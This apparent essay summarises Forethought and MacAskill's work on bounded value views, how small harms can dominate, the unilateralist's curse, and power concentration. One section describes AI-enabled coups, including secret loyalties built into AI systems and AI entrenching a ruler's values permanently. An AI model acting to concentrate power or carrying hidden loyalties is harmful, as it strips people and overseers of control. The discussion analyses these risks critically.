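This method assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, although setting it at 1 on each is only a convention. It also gives odd results when we learn that the universe is larger than we thought. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than people had believed. On an unbounded view, this makes the best feasible future over a billion times better. If we keep that future's value fixed at 1, we must shrink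 the value of everything else on that view, and the view loses nearly all its influence over choices whose effects we already knew. Forethought considers it absurd that discovering a larger universe should make views on which scale matters almost irrelevant.

An alternative is to compare the views in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, since neither limits how bad it can be. If so, −1 in the first row represents the same badness as −10,000 in the third, so every number in the first row should be multiplied by 10,000. Good futures seem to be equally good on the two bounded views, so their rows can keep the same unit.

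For the values in the table, this gives the best feasible future an average value of 3,334 and common-sense utopia 0.87. Common-sense utopia therefore falls from 0.533 of the best feasible value to 0.00026. A third method, *variance normalisation*, rescales the views so that the stakes are, in general, equally high on each. It also gives the unbounded view more influence over good futures than simple averaging does.

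The choice of method can reverse a decision. Forethought compares a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. Under simple averaging, the safe option is worth 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, far worse than extinction. Under the pairwise method, the safe option is worth about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. Under variance normalisation, the two are close, with the safe option slightly ahead.

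Forethought tentatively concludes from this that the most plausible methods give fussy views more weight when all the options are better than extinction. It also mentions the possible reply that someone who didn't yet know what the universe was like might give unbounded views most of their influence in possible worlds that offer far more value than ours, perhaps an infinite amount, and very little influence here.

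The method also affects how many people must be right. Suppose that agents who are right use a share s of resources perfectly and everyone else is neutral. One agent's share is enough to reach the ceiling on both bounded views, so simple averaging gives V = (s + 2)/3. One agent who is right then makes the future mostly great, with a value of 0.67, and seven billion make it near-best. The pairwise method gives V = (10,000s + 2)/10,002, so a mostly great future requires almost exactly five billion agents who are right and a near-best one almost exactly nine billion, the same as on a linear view.

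## When small amounts of harm count heavily

A low ceiling on value makes near-best futures easy to reach only if a view subtracts bads from goods before it applies the ceiling. *Separate aggregation* instead totals the goods and the bads separately, puts each total through its own curve that flattens towards a ceiling, and then adds the two results. Once goods are close to their ceiling, extra goods can't make up for further harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the more natural way to build a bounded view, but it makes the view fussy again.

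The curve from the low-ceiling example shows how this works. Let g and b again count star systems' worth of goods and bads, with one common-sense utopia as the unit, but apply the curve to each of them separately. Goods then approach a ceiling of 1 and bads a lower limit of −1, so

V = (1 − 2^−g) − (1 − 2^−b) = 2^−b − 2^−g.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of goods and one of bads to a future with five units of goods and no bads. On the curve above, joint aggregation gives the first future a value of 0.998 and the second 0.969. Separate aggregation also gives the second future 0.969, but gives the first only 0.499.

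### One star system in 10^22

If a civilization spreads good things across most of the reachable universe, 2^−g is too small to matter, and the formula becomes V = 2^−b. The value of the future then depends only on how much harm it contains. The last column of the table shows a version in which value has no lower limit and every star system of harm subtracts 0.5.

| Star systems of harm (b) | Value with a lower limit of −1 | Value with no lower limit |
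|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.001 | −4 |
| 10^12 (one agent's whole share) | about 0 | −500 billion |

One star system of misery among 10^22 halves the value of the future, and a near-best future can contain at most about 0.15 of one. So if one agent out of ten billion misuses a trillionth of its share, the future loses half its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare one part in 10^22 to the same share of the world's present wealth, which they put at $400 trillion. That share is about four millionths of a cent.

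On any pair of mirror-image curves, whatever their exact shape, one star system of misery removes as much value as a common-sense utopia would have by itself. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, as in one of Forethought's examples, one star system of misery leaves only 0.2. The easier it is on a given view to reach a great future through good things, the more value the first harm removes.

A tiny fraction of the universe can still contain a great deal of suffering. Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion inhabitants at any time, so one unit of harm is roughly a hundred billion people who are as badly off as those inhabitants are well off. If ten billion agents were equally responsible for the harm, each could have at most ten people that badly off across its trillion star systems in a mostly-great future, and only one or two in a near-best future.

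If both limits are raised, a future can contain more harm and still be mostly-great or near-best. If it takes 10^20 star systems to get halfway to either limit, up to 1% of all resources can go to harm in a mostly-great future, and up to 0.15% in a near-best one. But, as under joint aggregation, limits that high make common-sense utopia almost worthless.

Growth can also lower total value. Suppose that every settled star system contains a thousandth as much harm as good. Ten star systems are then worth 0.992, a thousand are worth 0.5, and ten thousand are worth 0.001. After the first ten, expansion adds almost no value from goods, while the harm keeps accumulating. Such a civilization would do best to stop at ten star systems, unless it could first reduce the proportion of harm in its settlements.

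### When bads have no lower limit

If goodness and badness have limits of equal size, harm can't make a future worse than extinction as long as goods are near their limit. A universe full of both bliss and torture would then have a value of about zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that badness has any meaningful limit, because it seems possible to make any dystopia twice as bad by making it larger or its suffering more intense.

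A lower limit also has an unpleasant consequence under separate aggregation. For example, a world with ten star systems of misery and nothing good has a value of −0.999. Adding one common-sense utopia and 10^21 more star systems of misery raises the value to −0.5. The view counts this as an improvement because the bads were already close to their limit and the goods were not.

Without a lower limit, two star systems of harm make the future no better than extinction, and anything more makes it worse. If one agent devoted its whole share to misery, the value would be about −500 billion. A two-in-a-trillion risk of this would cancel out a nearly certain best feasible future.

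A low but finite limit has a milder effect. If the worst possible amount of bads is ten times as bad as the best possible amount of goods is good, a mostly-great future can contain at most 0.07 of a star system of harm, and a near-best future at most 0.015.

A view with the opposite asymmetry would be easygoing. If bads could never subtract more than 0.1 from the value of the future, ten common-sense utopias would bring that value to about 0.9 even if every other star system were full of misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject such views as entirely implausible.

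### Restraint rather than agreement

Of the structures considered so far that anyone is likely to accept, separate aggregation with a low ceiling comes closest to requiring unanimity. It requires nearly everyone to avoid doing serious harm, but hardly anyone needs to know what the best future would be. If there is no harm at all, a single agent can still produce a near-best future.

On this view, an agent does no damage by filling a trillion star systems with monuments, creating slightly the wrong kind of bliss, or leaving everything untouched. The value of goods is so close to its upper limit that the waste makes no measurable difference.

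The formula has the same structure as Kremer's model of a firm in which every worker's mistakes spoil the whole product. If the agents do b1, b2, b3 and so on star systems' worth of harm, then

V = 2^−b1 × 2^−b2 × 2^−b3 × …

Each agent therefore contributes a factor that multiplies the value of the whole future. That factor is exactly 1 unless the agent does harm, whereas a worker in Kremer's firm lowers its output by being less than perfect.

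Restraint still takes some moral knowledge, because people often do harm without recognising it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* points out that even the victims of past moral catastrophes, such as rigid social hierarchies, often didn't see them as wrong. Future people might believe that digital beings are mere tools because that belief is convenient, or because they biased the training of the AI systems that advise them. They could also design beings that never complain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes digital minds that serve willingly and even enjoy it, and says this servitude might still be bad. If it is, asking those minds whether anything is wrong wouldn't reveal it.

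People also disagree about what counts as a harm. If death is bad in itself and a digital being dies whenever someone stops running it, ordinary computing could cause an enormous number of deaths. On some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, settling other star systems would be a catastrophe however well the settlers behaved. A single mistake about what is bad may therefore be enough to ruin the future, even though an agent can be wrong about every question of what is good without doing any damage.

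### Many independent chances to go wrong

Suppose that each of N agents has a probability ε of doing at least a star system's worth of harm, and that their errors are independent. The probability that none of them does so is

(1 − ε)^N.

For an even chance that nobody does serious harm, ε can be at most 1 − 0.5^(1/N), which is close to 0.69/N.

| Agents | Highest ε for an even chance of no serious harm | Highest ε for a 90% chance |
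|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 7 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 billion | 7 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

No known way of educating or selecting people has a failure rate as low as 7 in 100 billion. If one agent in a million went wrong, a civilization of ten billion would have about 10,000 offenders. Even if each misused only one star system, V would be about 2^−10,000.

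The requirement is stricter over longer periods. If a thousand agents each have a thousand separate chances to do serious harm, N is effectively a million. Agents could avoid this multiplication only if their good conduct became permanent, for instance through commitments that their successors couldn't undo.

Correlated errors improve the odds that no agent does serious harm. If each of a thousand agents has a 1% chance of doing serious harm, and their errors are independent, the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. If they all go wrong together or not at all, that chance is 99%. Correlation makes a majority vote less reliable, but it helps here because it leaves fewer separate ways to fail. However, a failure then means that every agent does serious harm, and if value has no lower limit, that larger loss may outweigh the better odds.

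### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study a closely related problem among people who all mean well. Each of several agents can carry out a project alone, and each independently estimates whether it would be good for everyone. A harmful project goes ahead if even one agent overestimates its value enough to act, which is more likely in a larger group. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few could do little harm, did so, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

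In the model, each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, p is about 16%. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

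A large civilization can rely on individual judgement only when a harm is obvious enough. Under the same assumptions, for an even chance that nobody makes the mistake, the true value must be about 3.2 standard deviations below zero with a thousand agents and 6.4 with ten billion. So the harm needs to be only twice as obvious for ten million times as many agents. This is encouraging about atrocities that nobody could mistake for a good thing, but it depends on errors following a bell curve, in which extreme errors are very rare. Real populations contain people with delusions, unusual doctrines and cruel desires, who are far more common than a bell curve of honest errors would predict.

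The closest parallel is a variant in which a project needs everybody, so any one agent can spoil it. In a Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. A single giantess refuses, so he stays in the underworld. A future without serious harm likewise requires every agent to refrain from causing such harm.

The match is incomplete. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone is trying to serve the common good. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post criticising how people use the argument, notes that the argument's conclusion no longer follows if the agents have different values. In the civilization considered here, some agents may do harm because they don't care about the victims or because they enjoy it. Bostrom and colleagues also model the project as happening once, with the same result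 however many agents would have carried it out. Under separate aggregation, each further agent who does harm lowers the value again.

These differences limit how far the paper's remedies would help. Under its *principle of conformity*, well-meaning agents should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They can pool their evidence, demand a higher estimated benefit before acting, or defer to a majority vote. With a bell-curve prior, two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. Such rules can remove most accidental harm among people who follow them, but an agent who is indifferent to harm has no reason to follow them.

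Conformity also doesn't help when most people are wrong about what is harmful, because a rule that makes everyone defer to the majority then allows the harm to continue. Bostrom and colleagues grant that dissidents and visionaries often brought about what we now regard as progress. The LessWrong post cites Harriet Tubman, who broke the law to help people escape from slavery.

### Can enforcement replace agreement?

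A civilization could instead stop agents from doing harm whether or not they agree. Then only a coalition strong enough to make and enforce the rules would have to be right about what counts as harm, rather than all ten billion agents. If a majority vote decided the rules and everyone had to comply, a bare majority would be enough, and its members wouldn't need to agree on what the best future is.

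Replacing billions of independent judgements with one collective judgement could greatly improve a civilization's odds of avoiding serious harm. A coalition with a 90% chance of identifying every serious harm, and the power to prevent them all, would give the civilization a 90% chance of avoiding serious harm. Without the coalition, each of ten billion independent agents would need an error rate of about 1 in 100 billion to give the civilization the same chance.

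But the enforcement has to be almost perfect. Suppose again that one agent in a million would ruin a star system if nobody intervened. To have an even chance of stopping all 10,000 of these agents, the enforcers must have about a 99.993% chance of stopping each one. If agents can defend their own territory more easily than others can attack it, as MacAskill and Assadi expect, intervening after settlement would be very hard. The coalition would probably have to build the safeguards into whatever the settlers took with them.

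Being right about ethics also doesn't give people the power to enforce their view. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with the correct moral view would be more likely than others to win a contest of force. They are also unsure whether rival groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented people from carrying out threats made in bargaining, which is only one kind of harm, or whether such a system would be stable.

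An enforcer who bans too much loses little value on this view. If a cautious coalition forbade 99% of harmless activities, the remaining 1% would still produce many times the goods needed to reach the upper limit on their value. On a linear view, the same policy might lose 99% of the future's value.

The greater danger is that enforcement itself causes harm. *No Easy Eutopia* warns that a society might become so afraid of moral error that it turns paranoid and overbearing, and causes great harm or stifles the freedom and openness that progress needs. Under separate aggregation, the harms of enforcement count as heavily as any others. If policing left ten people per agent in misery, through wrongful punishment for example, the total would be a hundred billion people, and the value of the future would fall by half even if the police prevented every other harm. Less openness would also make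 it harder to discover errors in the official list of harms.

### Is so much sensitivity plausible?

Separate aggregation is attractive mainly because goods elsewhere don't make suffering matter less. Under joint aggregation, one star system of misery lowers the value of an otherwise empty universe by 0.5, but it lowers the value of a universe with ten common-sense utopias by only 0.001. With a million utopias, the loss would be too small to notice, even though the star system's hundred billion miserable people would be no better off than in the otherwise empty universe.

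*The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an article on utilitarianism.net, presents the philosopher Robert Nozick's related point that a person who suffers now for their own greater benefit later is compensated, but a person who suffers for someone else's benefit isn't. This gives some support to counting bads separately from goods. It doesn't support this particular formula, which lets one person's joy outweigh another's suffering until goods become plentiful.

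Separate aggregation also avoids scale tipping, Moorhouse and MacAskill's main objection to joint aggregation. But under separate aggregation, value drops suddenly when the first star system of misery appears in a nearly perfect universe. Both methods make a tiny fraction of the universe decisive, and it isn't clear that either drop is easier to accept than the other.

The philosopher Derek Parfit considered the view that each further good life adds less value while each further bad life is just as bad. He imagined a century with an enormous population, nearly all of them far better off than most people today, in which one person in ten billion has a life that isn't worth living. If the population is large enough, the few bad lives outweigh all the good ones, and Parfit found this absurd. The same proportion across 10^22 common-sense utopias would be ten miserable people per star system,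 or a trillion star systems' worth of harm. If value has no lower limit, that future would be about 500 billion times as bad as the best feasible future is good. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit still held that there are strong objections to views on which extra good lives add less and less value, towards an upper limit.

A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum summary objected that it's also hard to say what counts as a separate item. Suppose that everyone in 10^22 common-sense utopias has a wonderful life with a millionth as much pain as joy. If the items are moments, the pain adds up to 10^16 star systems of bads, and the future is worth nothing. If they are whole lives, there are no bads and the future is perfect. If they are galaxies, an agent could mistreat millions of people without adding to the bads, as long as the galaxy as a whole was happy. So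 how much restraint the view requires depends on what counts as an item, which the formula doesn't specify.

The commenter proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that flattens as the population grows. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a similar view. For example, suppose the population is large enough for the function to be flat, and a share h of people are as badly off as the rest are well off. The value of the future is then 1 − 2h, so a near-best future can have up to 5% of its people in misery and a mostly-great one up to 25%. Misery in one star system out of 10^22 would make no noticeable difference.

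That proposal also avoids scale tipping, as MacAskill acknowledged. He objected that it must apply only to the difference humanity makes, since it would otherwise be linear in practice, and that it would probably imply that near-term extinction was much better than survival. The commenter agreed that these were significant weaknesses and said they were partly why they preferred total utilitarianism, on which a tiny amount of harm reduces value only slightly.

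There is a real case against counting goods and bads separately, but the alternatives that keep a low ceiling also have serious problems. Someone who finds all of these views unacceptable can give up the low ceiling. The required restraint then becomes much less strict, but a larger share of agents must use their resources well.

### Views on which goods can't outweigh extreme suffering

Several suffering-focused views similarly require a near-best future to contain very little harm, but without assuming a limit on how much value goods can add. *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* raises the questions of whether any supposed good can outweigh extreme suffering and whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. If nothing can outweigh extreme suffering, no number of happy galaxies can make up for one torture chamber.

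Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how a bounded view can turn into strict negative utilitarianism. Suppose a view sets a ceiling on the value of goods but no lower limit on bads. If the ceiling is lowered further and further, then in the limit only bads count. The best possible future is then one without suffering, which is exactly as good as painless extinction. The scale for near-best futures no longer applies, because it gives the best future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0.

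*Lexical* views count good things as valuable but give extreme suffering absolute priority, so no amount of good makes up for any of it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) discusses such a priority in practice and replies to an objection that compares a near-perfect paradise with a small hell. These views don't fit the scale either. Under expected utility theory, a small enough risk of a bad outcome is worth taking for a better one, but a strict lexical view rules out any added risk of extreme suffering, however small, for the sake of more happiness. If a great future must contain no extreme suffering, every agent has to refrain from causing it or be prevented from doing so.

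Absolute moral rules can require the same conduct without making a near-best future so easy to lose. Someone may hold that nobody should torture, whatever the benefits, and still think that one act of torture in a distant galaxy hardly reduces the value of everything else. That person would ask all ten billion agents to refrain, but wouldn't conclude that a single violation had prevented the civilization from reaching a near-best future.

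## When a few actors control large shares

So far, the agents in the illustrative civilization have owned a trillion star systems each. If a few actors owned most of the star systems instead, one mistaken actor could waste a tenth or even half of the total, and the future could depend on the values of a handful of people. How much this matters depends on how a view adds up value, and on some views a civilization has better prospects with few rulers than with many.

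### How shares could become concentrated

A few actors could gain control of large shares by being the first to claim resources in space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill points out that the first country or company to claim resources on this scale could outgrow all the others without fighting them, and so turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. He thinks it reasonably likely that distant star systems will also go to whoever grabs them first, a rule he calls "seizers keepers". That rule would favour the people most willing and able to seize territory, who may be no more likely than others to use it well. Giving everyone alive an equal share wouldn't guarantee a good outcome either. Forethought notes that many star systems might then go to people who have no use for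 them or who squander them.

A few actors could also gain control through a coup. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. Heads of state, military officials and leaders of advanced AI projects would be best placed to use such systems to seize power, even in established democracies. They could create an AI workforce loyal only to them, build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people rely on, or keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

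Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, inherently tends to concentrate power because it soon makes human labour worthless. Whoever built it would have to decide whom it obeyed. Forethought suggests that if it soon did nearly all of the world's work, the company or government in charge of it might gradually become something like a world government.

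Rulers have always died, and their successors have often had different goals. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how advanced AI could end this turnover. A ruler could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in several places. Officials could reload the original from time to time to check that later versions hadn't drifted. MacAskill also imagines Stalin training close AI imitations of himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with them. Such a regime might not need surveillance, because it could design citizens who approved of it.

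If a hundred rulers follow one another, a bad one may have time to waste only a small part of the resources the civilization could use, but if one ruler or one set of values lasts forever, the use of all the remaining resources depends on whether that ruler or those values are good.

### What one large actor can ruin

Suppose one large actor is wrong about ethics and wastes all its resources without doing harm, while everyone else is exactly right. The table shows the largest share of resources this actor can hold before each kind of future becomes impossible.

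| How value adds up | Limit for a mostly-great future | Limit for a near-best future |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50% | 10% |
| Product of ten civilization-wide factors, with the actor wrong on all ten | 6.7% | 1% |
| Ceiling, with 10^20 star systems needed to get halfway | 99% | 97% |
| Ceiling, with one star system needed to get halfway | all but one star system | all but 3.3 star systems |

On an additive view, a mistaken actor with 11% of resources rules out a near-best future, and one with more than half rules out a mostly-great one. The loss is only the actor's own share, so a billion small agents with the same combined share and the same mistakes would cause the same loss.

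The losses grow much faster when value is a product of civilization-wide factors and each factor is the share of resources whose owners are right about one issue. An actor with share s who is wrong about all N issues reduces every factor to 1 − s, so the value of the future is

V = (1 − s)^N.

If an actor with 20% of resources is wrong about ten issues that affect everyone, the future is worth 0.8^10, or about 0.11. An actor with a fifth of the resources has then destroyed almost nine-tenths of the value. The future would still be worth 0.8 if the actor were wrong about only one issue, or if it were wrong about all ten but its mistakes affected only its own territory. A large actor is therefore most dangerous on issues that affect everyone, such as the legal status of digital beings. If votes count in proportion to resources, an actor with more than half the resources decides every such issue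 alone.

When small amounts of harm count heavily, any actor, large or small, can ruin the future. One star system of misery halves the future's value, whether the actor responsible controls a trillion star systems or 2 × 10^21. A larger share matters only if value has no lower limit. If it has none and each star system of harm subtracts 0.5, an actor who filled 20% of the universe with misery would bring the future's value to about −10^21.

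A view that puts a low ceiling on value and adds goods and bads together allows by far the most waste. One actor could own all but four star systems and fill its share with monuments, and the future would still be near-best if the other four contained common-sense utopias. The same isn't true of harm, because goods must still outweigh bads.

### How concentration changes the odds

The calculations above assume that the large actor is wrong. We can also ask how the number of actors affects the chances of a good future before anyone knows who will hold power. Suppose that n actors have equal shares, that each is exactly right with probability p, that their errors are independent, and that any actor who is wrong wastes its whole share. On an additive view, the value of the future is the fraction of actors who are right, which averages p for any n.

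The spread around that average does depend on n. The standard deviation of V is √(p(1 − p)/n), so with p = 0.3 it falls from 0.46 with one actor to 0.14 with ten and 0.005 with ten thousand. The number of actors can therefore greatly change the chance that V crosses a threshold.

| Equal actors | Mostly great, p = 0.3 | Mostly great, p = 0.6 | Near-best, p = 0.6 | Near-best, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
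| 1 | 30% | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 15% | 83% | 5% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 98% | about 0 | 99% |

With very many actors, the fraction who are right is almost certain to be close to p, each actor's chance of being right. A mostly-great future is then nearly certain if p is above 0.5 and nearly impossible if it is below. For a near-best future, the threshold is 0.9. So if each actor has a 60% chance of being right, spreading power widely makes a mostly-great future nearly certain and a near-best one nearly impossible.

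Someone who wanted the best chance of a near-best future might therefore prefer a single ruler, but an additive view gives no reason for that preference, because the average value is 0.6 with or without one.

A low ceiling gives a reason to prefer many actors. If one actor who is right can bring the future close to the ceiling, and nobody does any harm, the chance of a near-best future is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of actors and p is each actor's independent chance of being right. With p = 0.3, the chance of a near-best future rises from 30% with one actor to 97% with ten.

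When small amounts of harm count heavily, fewer actors are better, because each extra one is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose each has a 10% chance of creating at least one star system of misery. The chance that nobody does is 90% with one actor, 35% with ten and about 1 in 40,000 with a hundred. Even if the struggle for power favoured cruel people and a sole ruler had a 60% chance of doing such harm, the chance of avoiding it would be 40%, still slightly better than with ten ordinary actors. But a sole ruler who wanted misery could fill the universe with it, and if value has no lower limit, that possibility could easily outweigh the better odds.

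All of this depends on p, and opinions about p differ widely. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what is valuable, come to want it and mostly achieve it. If these readers are right, which Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt, p is close to 1 and concentration does little damage on any of these views of value.

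### MacAskill's argument for a single decision-maker

When value is a product of factors, concentrating control in fewer actors can raise even the average value of the future. Suppose there are five civilization-wide issues, and each actor has a 60% chance of being right about all of them and a 40% chance of being wrong about all of them. With one actor, the average value is 0.6. With very many actors, each factor is almost exactly 0.6, so the value is about 0.6^5, or 0.08.

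In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill draws a similar conclusion from the toy model in which correlated factors raise the average value of the future. He suggests that it can be better for one decision-maker to make all the crucial decisions, even if they would probably do somewhat worse on each than many separate decision-makers would. One decision-maker might get everything right, but many would almost certainly get some things wrong, and those mistakes would ruin the total value because the model multiplies the factors together.

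Suppose that five groups each decide one issue, and each has an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 33%. A ruler who is equally likely to get everything right or everything wrong has a 50% chance of a perfect future, despite being much less reliable on each issue. Each group would need an 87% chance of being right to match this.

The benefit depends entirely on the assumption that a ruler who is right about one issue is right about the rest. If the ruler's five judgements are independent, the chance of a perfect future falls to 3%. Giving one ruler every decision doesn't by itself make those judgements correlated, since the ruler might be right about wellbeing and disastrously wrong about digital beings.

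The alternatives to a single ruler may also be better than the argument assumes, because majority votes are very reliable when voters are more likely than not to be right and make mistakes independently of one another.

MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but acknowledges that it goes against the rest of his essay, which recommends spreading power more widely. The essay's main proposals include using several suppliers for military AI, having several branches of government oversee it, and developing superintelligence through a multilateral project. He says that centralised power has a terrible track record, so people should handle the argument with care and investigate it much more thoroughly before acting on it.

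### Whether anyone who is right is among the rulers

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that when power is concentrated in a small group, the group is less likely to include someone with the correct moral view. Suppose 1% of people are right and rulers are a random sample of the population. Ten rulers would include at least one person who is right about 10% of the time, a hundred would 63% of the time, and a thousand almost always would. If only one person in a million is right, or about 8,000 people today, even a thousand rulers would have a 0.1% chance of including one. It would take nearly 700,000 rulers to give an even chance.

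On a purely additive view, concentrating control in a few actors makes no difference to the average. If 1% of people are right, ten rulers have about a 10% chance of including someone who is right, but that person would typically control a tenth of all resources, so the average share controlled by people who are right is still 1%. Representation matters if one ruler who is right can achieve much more than their share would suggest. This can happen under a low ceiling, or when most of the other rulers have little use for most of what they could own.

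Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* explores the second possibility with a toy model that it credits to MacAskill. The model has a few "bodhisattvas", who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings, and a few "rivals", who want just as much space for an incompatible purpose, such as leaving it untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Everyone else is an "easygoer", who cares about nearby galaxies but hardly at all about distant ones.

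An auction then divides up space. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, while the distant galaxies stay cheap, so bodhisattvas and rivals buy nearly everything. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the fraction of value achieved is

V = B/(B + R).

When there are few rulers, probably none of them is a bodhisattva, and each additional ruler raises the chance that at least one is. Once there are enough rulers to include several bodhisattvas and several rivals, adding more makes the result more predictable but leaves its average at p/(p + q), where p and q are the proportions of bodhisattvas and rivals in the population.

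The table below applies the model to Forethought's example, in which one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value of the whole future to zero, perhaps by triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. Forethought guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, and the table uses one in 100,000.

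| Rulers | Average value without destroyers | Average value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

There can be too many rulers as well as too few, because any one of them might destroy a great deal. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so, partly because the other rulers could demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system. It therefore gives this risk less weight than the benefits of diversity.

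The essay estimates that about 10,000 to a million rulers would be best for reaching a near-best future, based on rough guesses about how common bodhisattvas are. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to do good with most of their resources. Of those, 10% to 50% might reflect in the right way, and 1% to 100% of that smaller group might start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these figures gives a range from one person in a million to one in four, which is too wide to support a precise recommendation. The essay warns that its results are very sensitive to such guesses.

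The number of rivals matters just as much. If more than a tenth of rulers are rivals, a few devoted bodhisattvas can no longer buy distant galaxies cheaply, so they don't achieve much. Forethought considers it plausible that people will come to want far more space as they grow richer and satisfy their other desires.

Rulers are rarely a random sample of people. Those who seize power together are likely to be close colleagues with similar backgrounds, such as the staff of one AI company. If ten rulers share a single moral outlook, they count as one draw rather than ten, and the chance that they include someone who is right falls from 10% to 1%. Many ways of gaining power also favour people with bad values. Forethought says that including these considerations, along with the unfairness of extreme concentration, would probably favour spreading power more widely than the model recommends.

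Rulers can also change one another's minds. A dictator may hear only from flatterers who depend on him, whereas rulers who are equals are freer to disagree. According to the essay, most of this benefit would probably come from moving from one ruler to somewhere between ten and a hundred. Adding more rulers, up to about 10,000, also makes it more likely that one will develop a rare moral view that the others come to accept. These effects would raise p, which the simple models of concentration treat as fixed.

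### Does fussiness justify seeking power?

If a fussy view is right and other people are unlikely to adopt it, most value is lost unless someone who holds that view controls most resources. Someone confident in such a view might conclude that the best thing to do is gain as much power as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill respond to this argument in *Convergence and Compromise* by considering what would happen if different beings reflected on ethics under good conditions.

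In one scenario, beings with different preferences almost never converge on the same view. In another, humans generally converge with one another, but not with aliens or AI systems. In the third, a reasonably large fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems all converge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that convergence only among humans, which many people expect, is less likely than either almost no convergence or broad convergence, because whatever made humans converge would probably influence other kinds of minds too. Almost no convergence would support seeking power, but they think broad convergence should guide our actions much more.

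Their main reason is numerical. Suppose there is almost no convergence, and someone has a billionth of the world's power. The future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if this person controlled everything. That fraction is larger than the person's share of power because they might influence important decisions or trade with others. If they spend their life seeking power and increase it a hundredfold, the future achieves a millionth of that value instead, a gain of about one part in a million.

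Now suppose there is broad convergence, with an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future that achieves 10% of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 adds 0.00001 × 0.1, which is also one part in a million. Raising the value of the surviving future by one part in a million adds nearly as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a person who devoted their life to either aim could do more than this. If so, the best actions that don't involve seeking power achieve more under broad convergence than very successful power-seeking achieves without it.

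The comparison depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought almost no convergence was 99 times as likely as broad convergence would need to have 99 times as much effect on the chance of survival, raising it by about a tenth of a percentage point, for the two strategies to break even. Very few people could expect to do that. The comparison also treats one part in a million as equally important in both scenarios, although the best future is the person's own ideal in one and widely agreed on in the other.

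Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a second reason, which they call much more debatable. If there is broad convergence, a person might care more about what happens. MacAskill thinks he would then be much more likely to end up, after reflection, with strong preferences about the whole cosmos. Without convergence, he expects his preferences to stay closer to present-day common sense, so less would be at stake for him.

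The numerical reply is weakest for the people whose ambitions matter most, because, as the essay concedes in a footnote, it "only goes through if you are not already extremely powerful". Suppose an actor who already has 10% of all resources could double that share. If there is almost no convergence and the actor's view is additive, doubling it would gain a tenth of all achievable value by the actor's standards, 100,000 times the gain in the example. To match that gain under broad convergence without seeking power, the actor would have to raise the value of the surviving future from 10% to 22.5% of what is possible.

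Other reasons for restraint also apply to powerful people. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that people usually achieve more when they pursue aims that others share, and that others have good reason to distrust anyone who seems to be after power. Someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be would also want everyone to enlarge the total instead of fighting over shares.

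He also recommends being sceptical of oneself. People who gain power may give in to temptation, surround themselves with flatterers or stop caring about their original ideals. They may also have been wrong about their motives from the start, since sincerely believing that one would use power well can be an effective way to get it.

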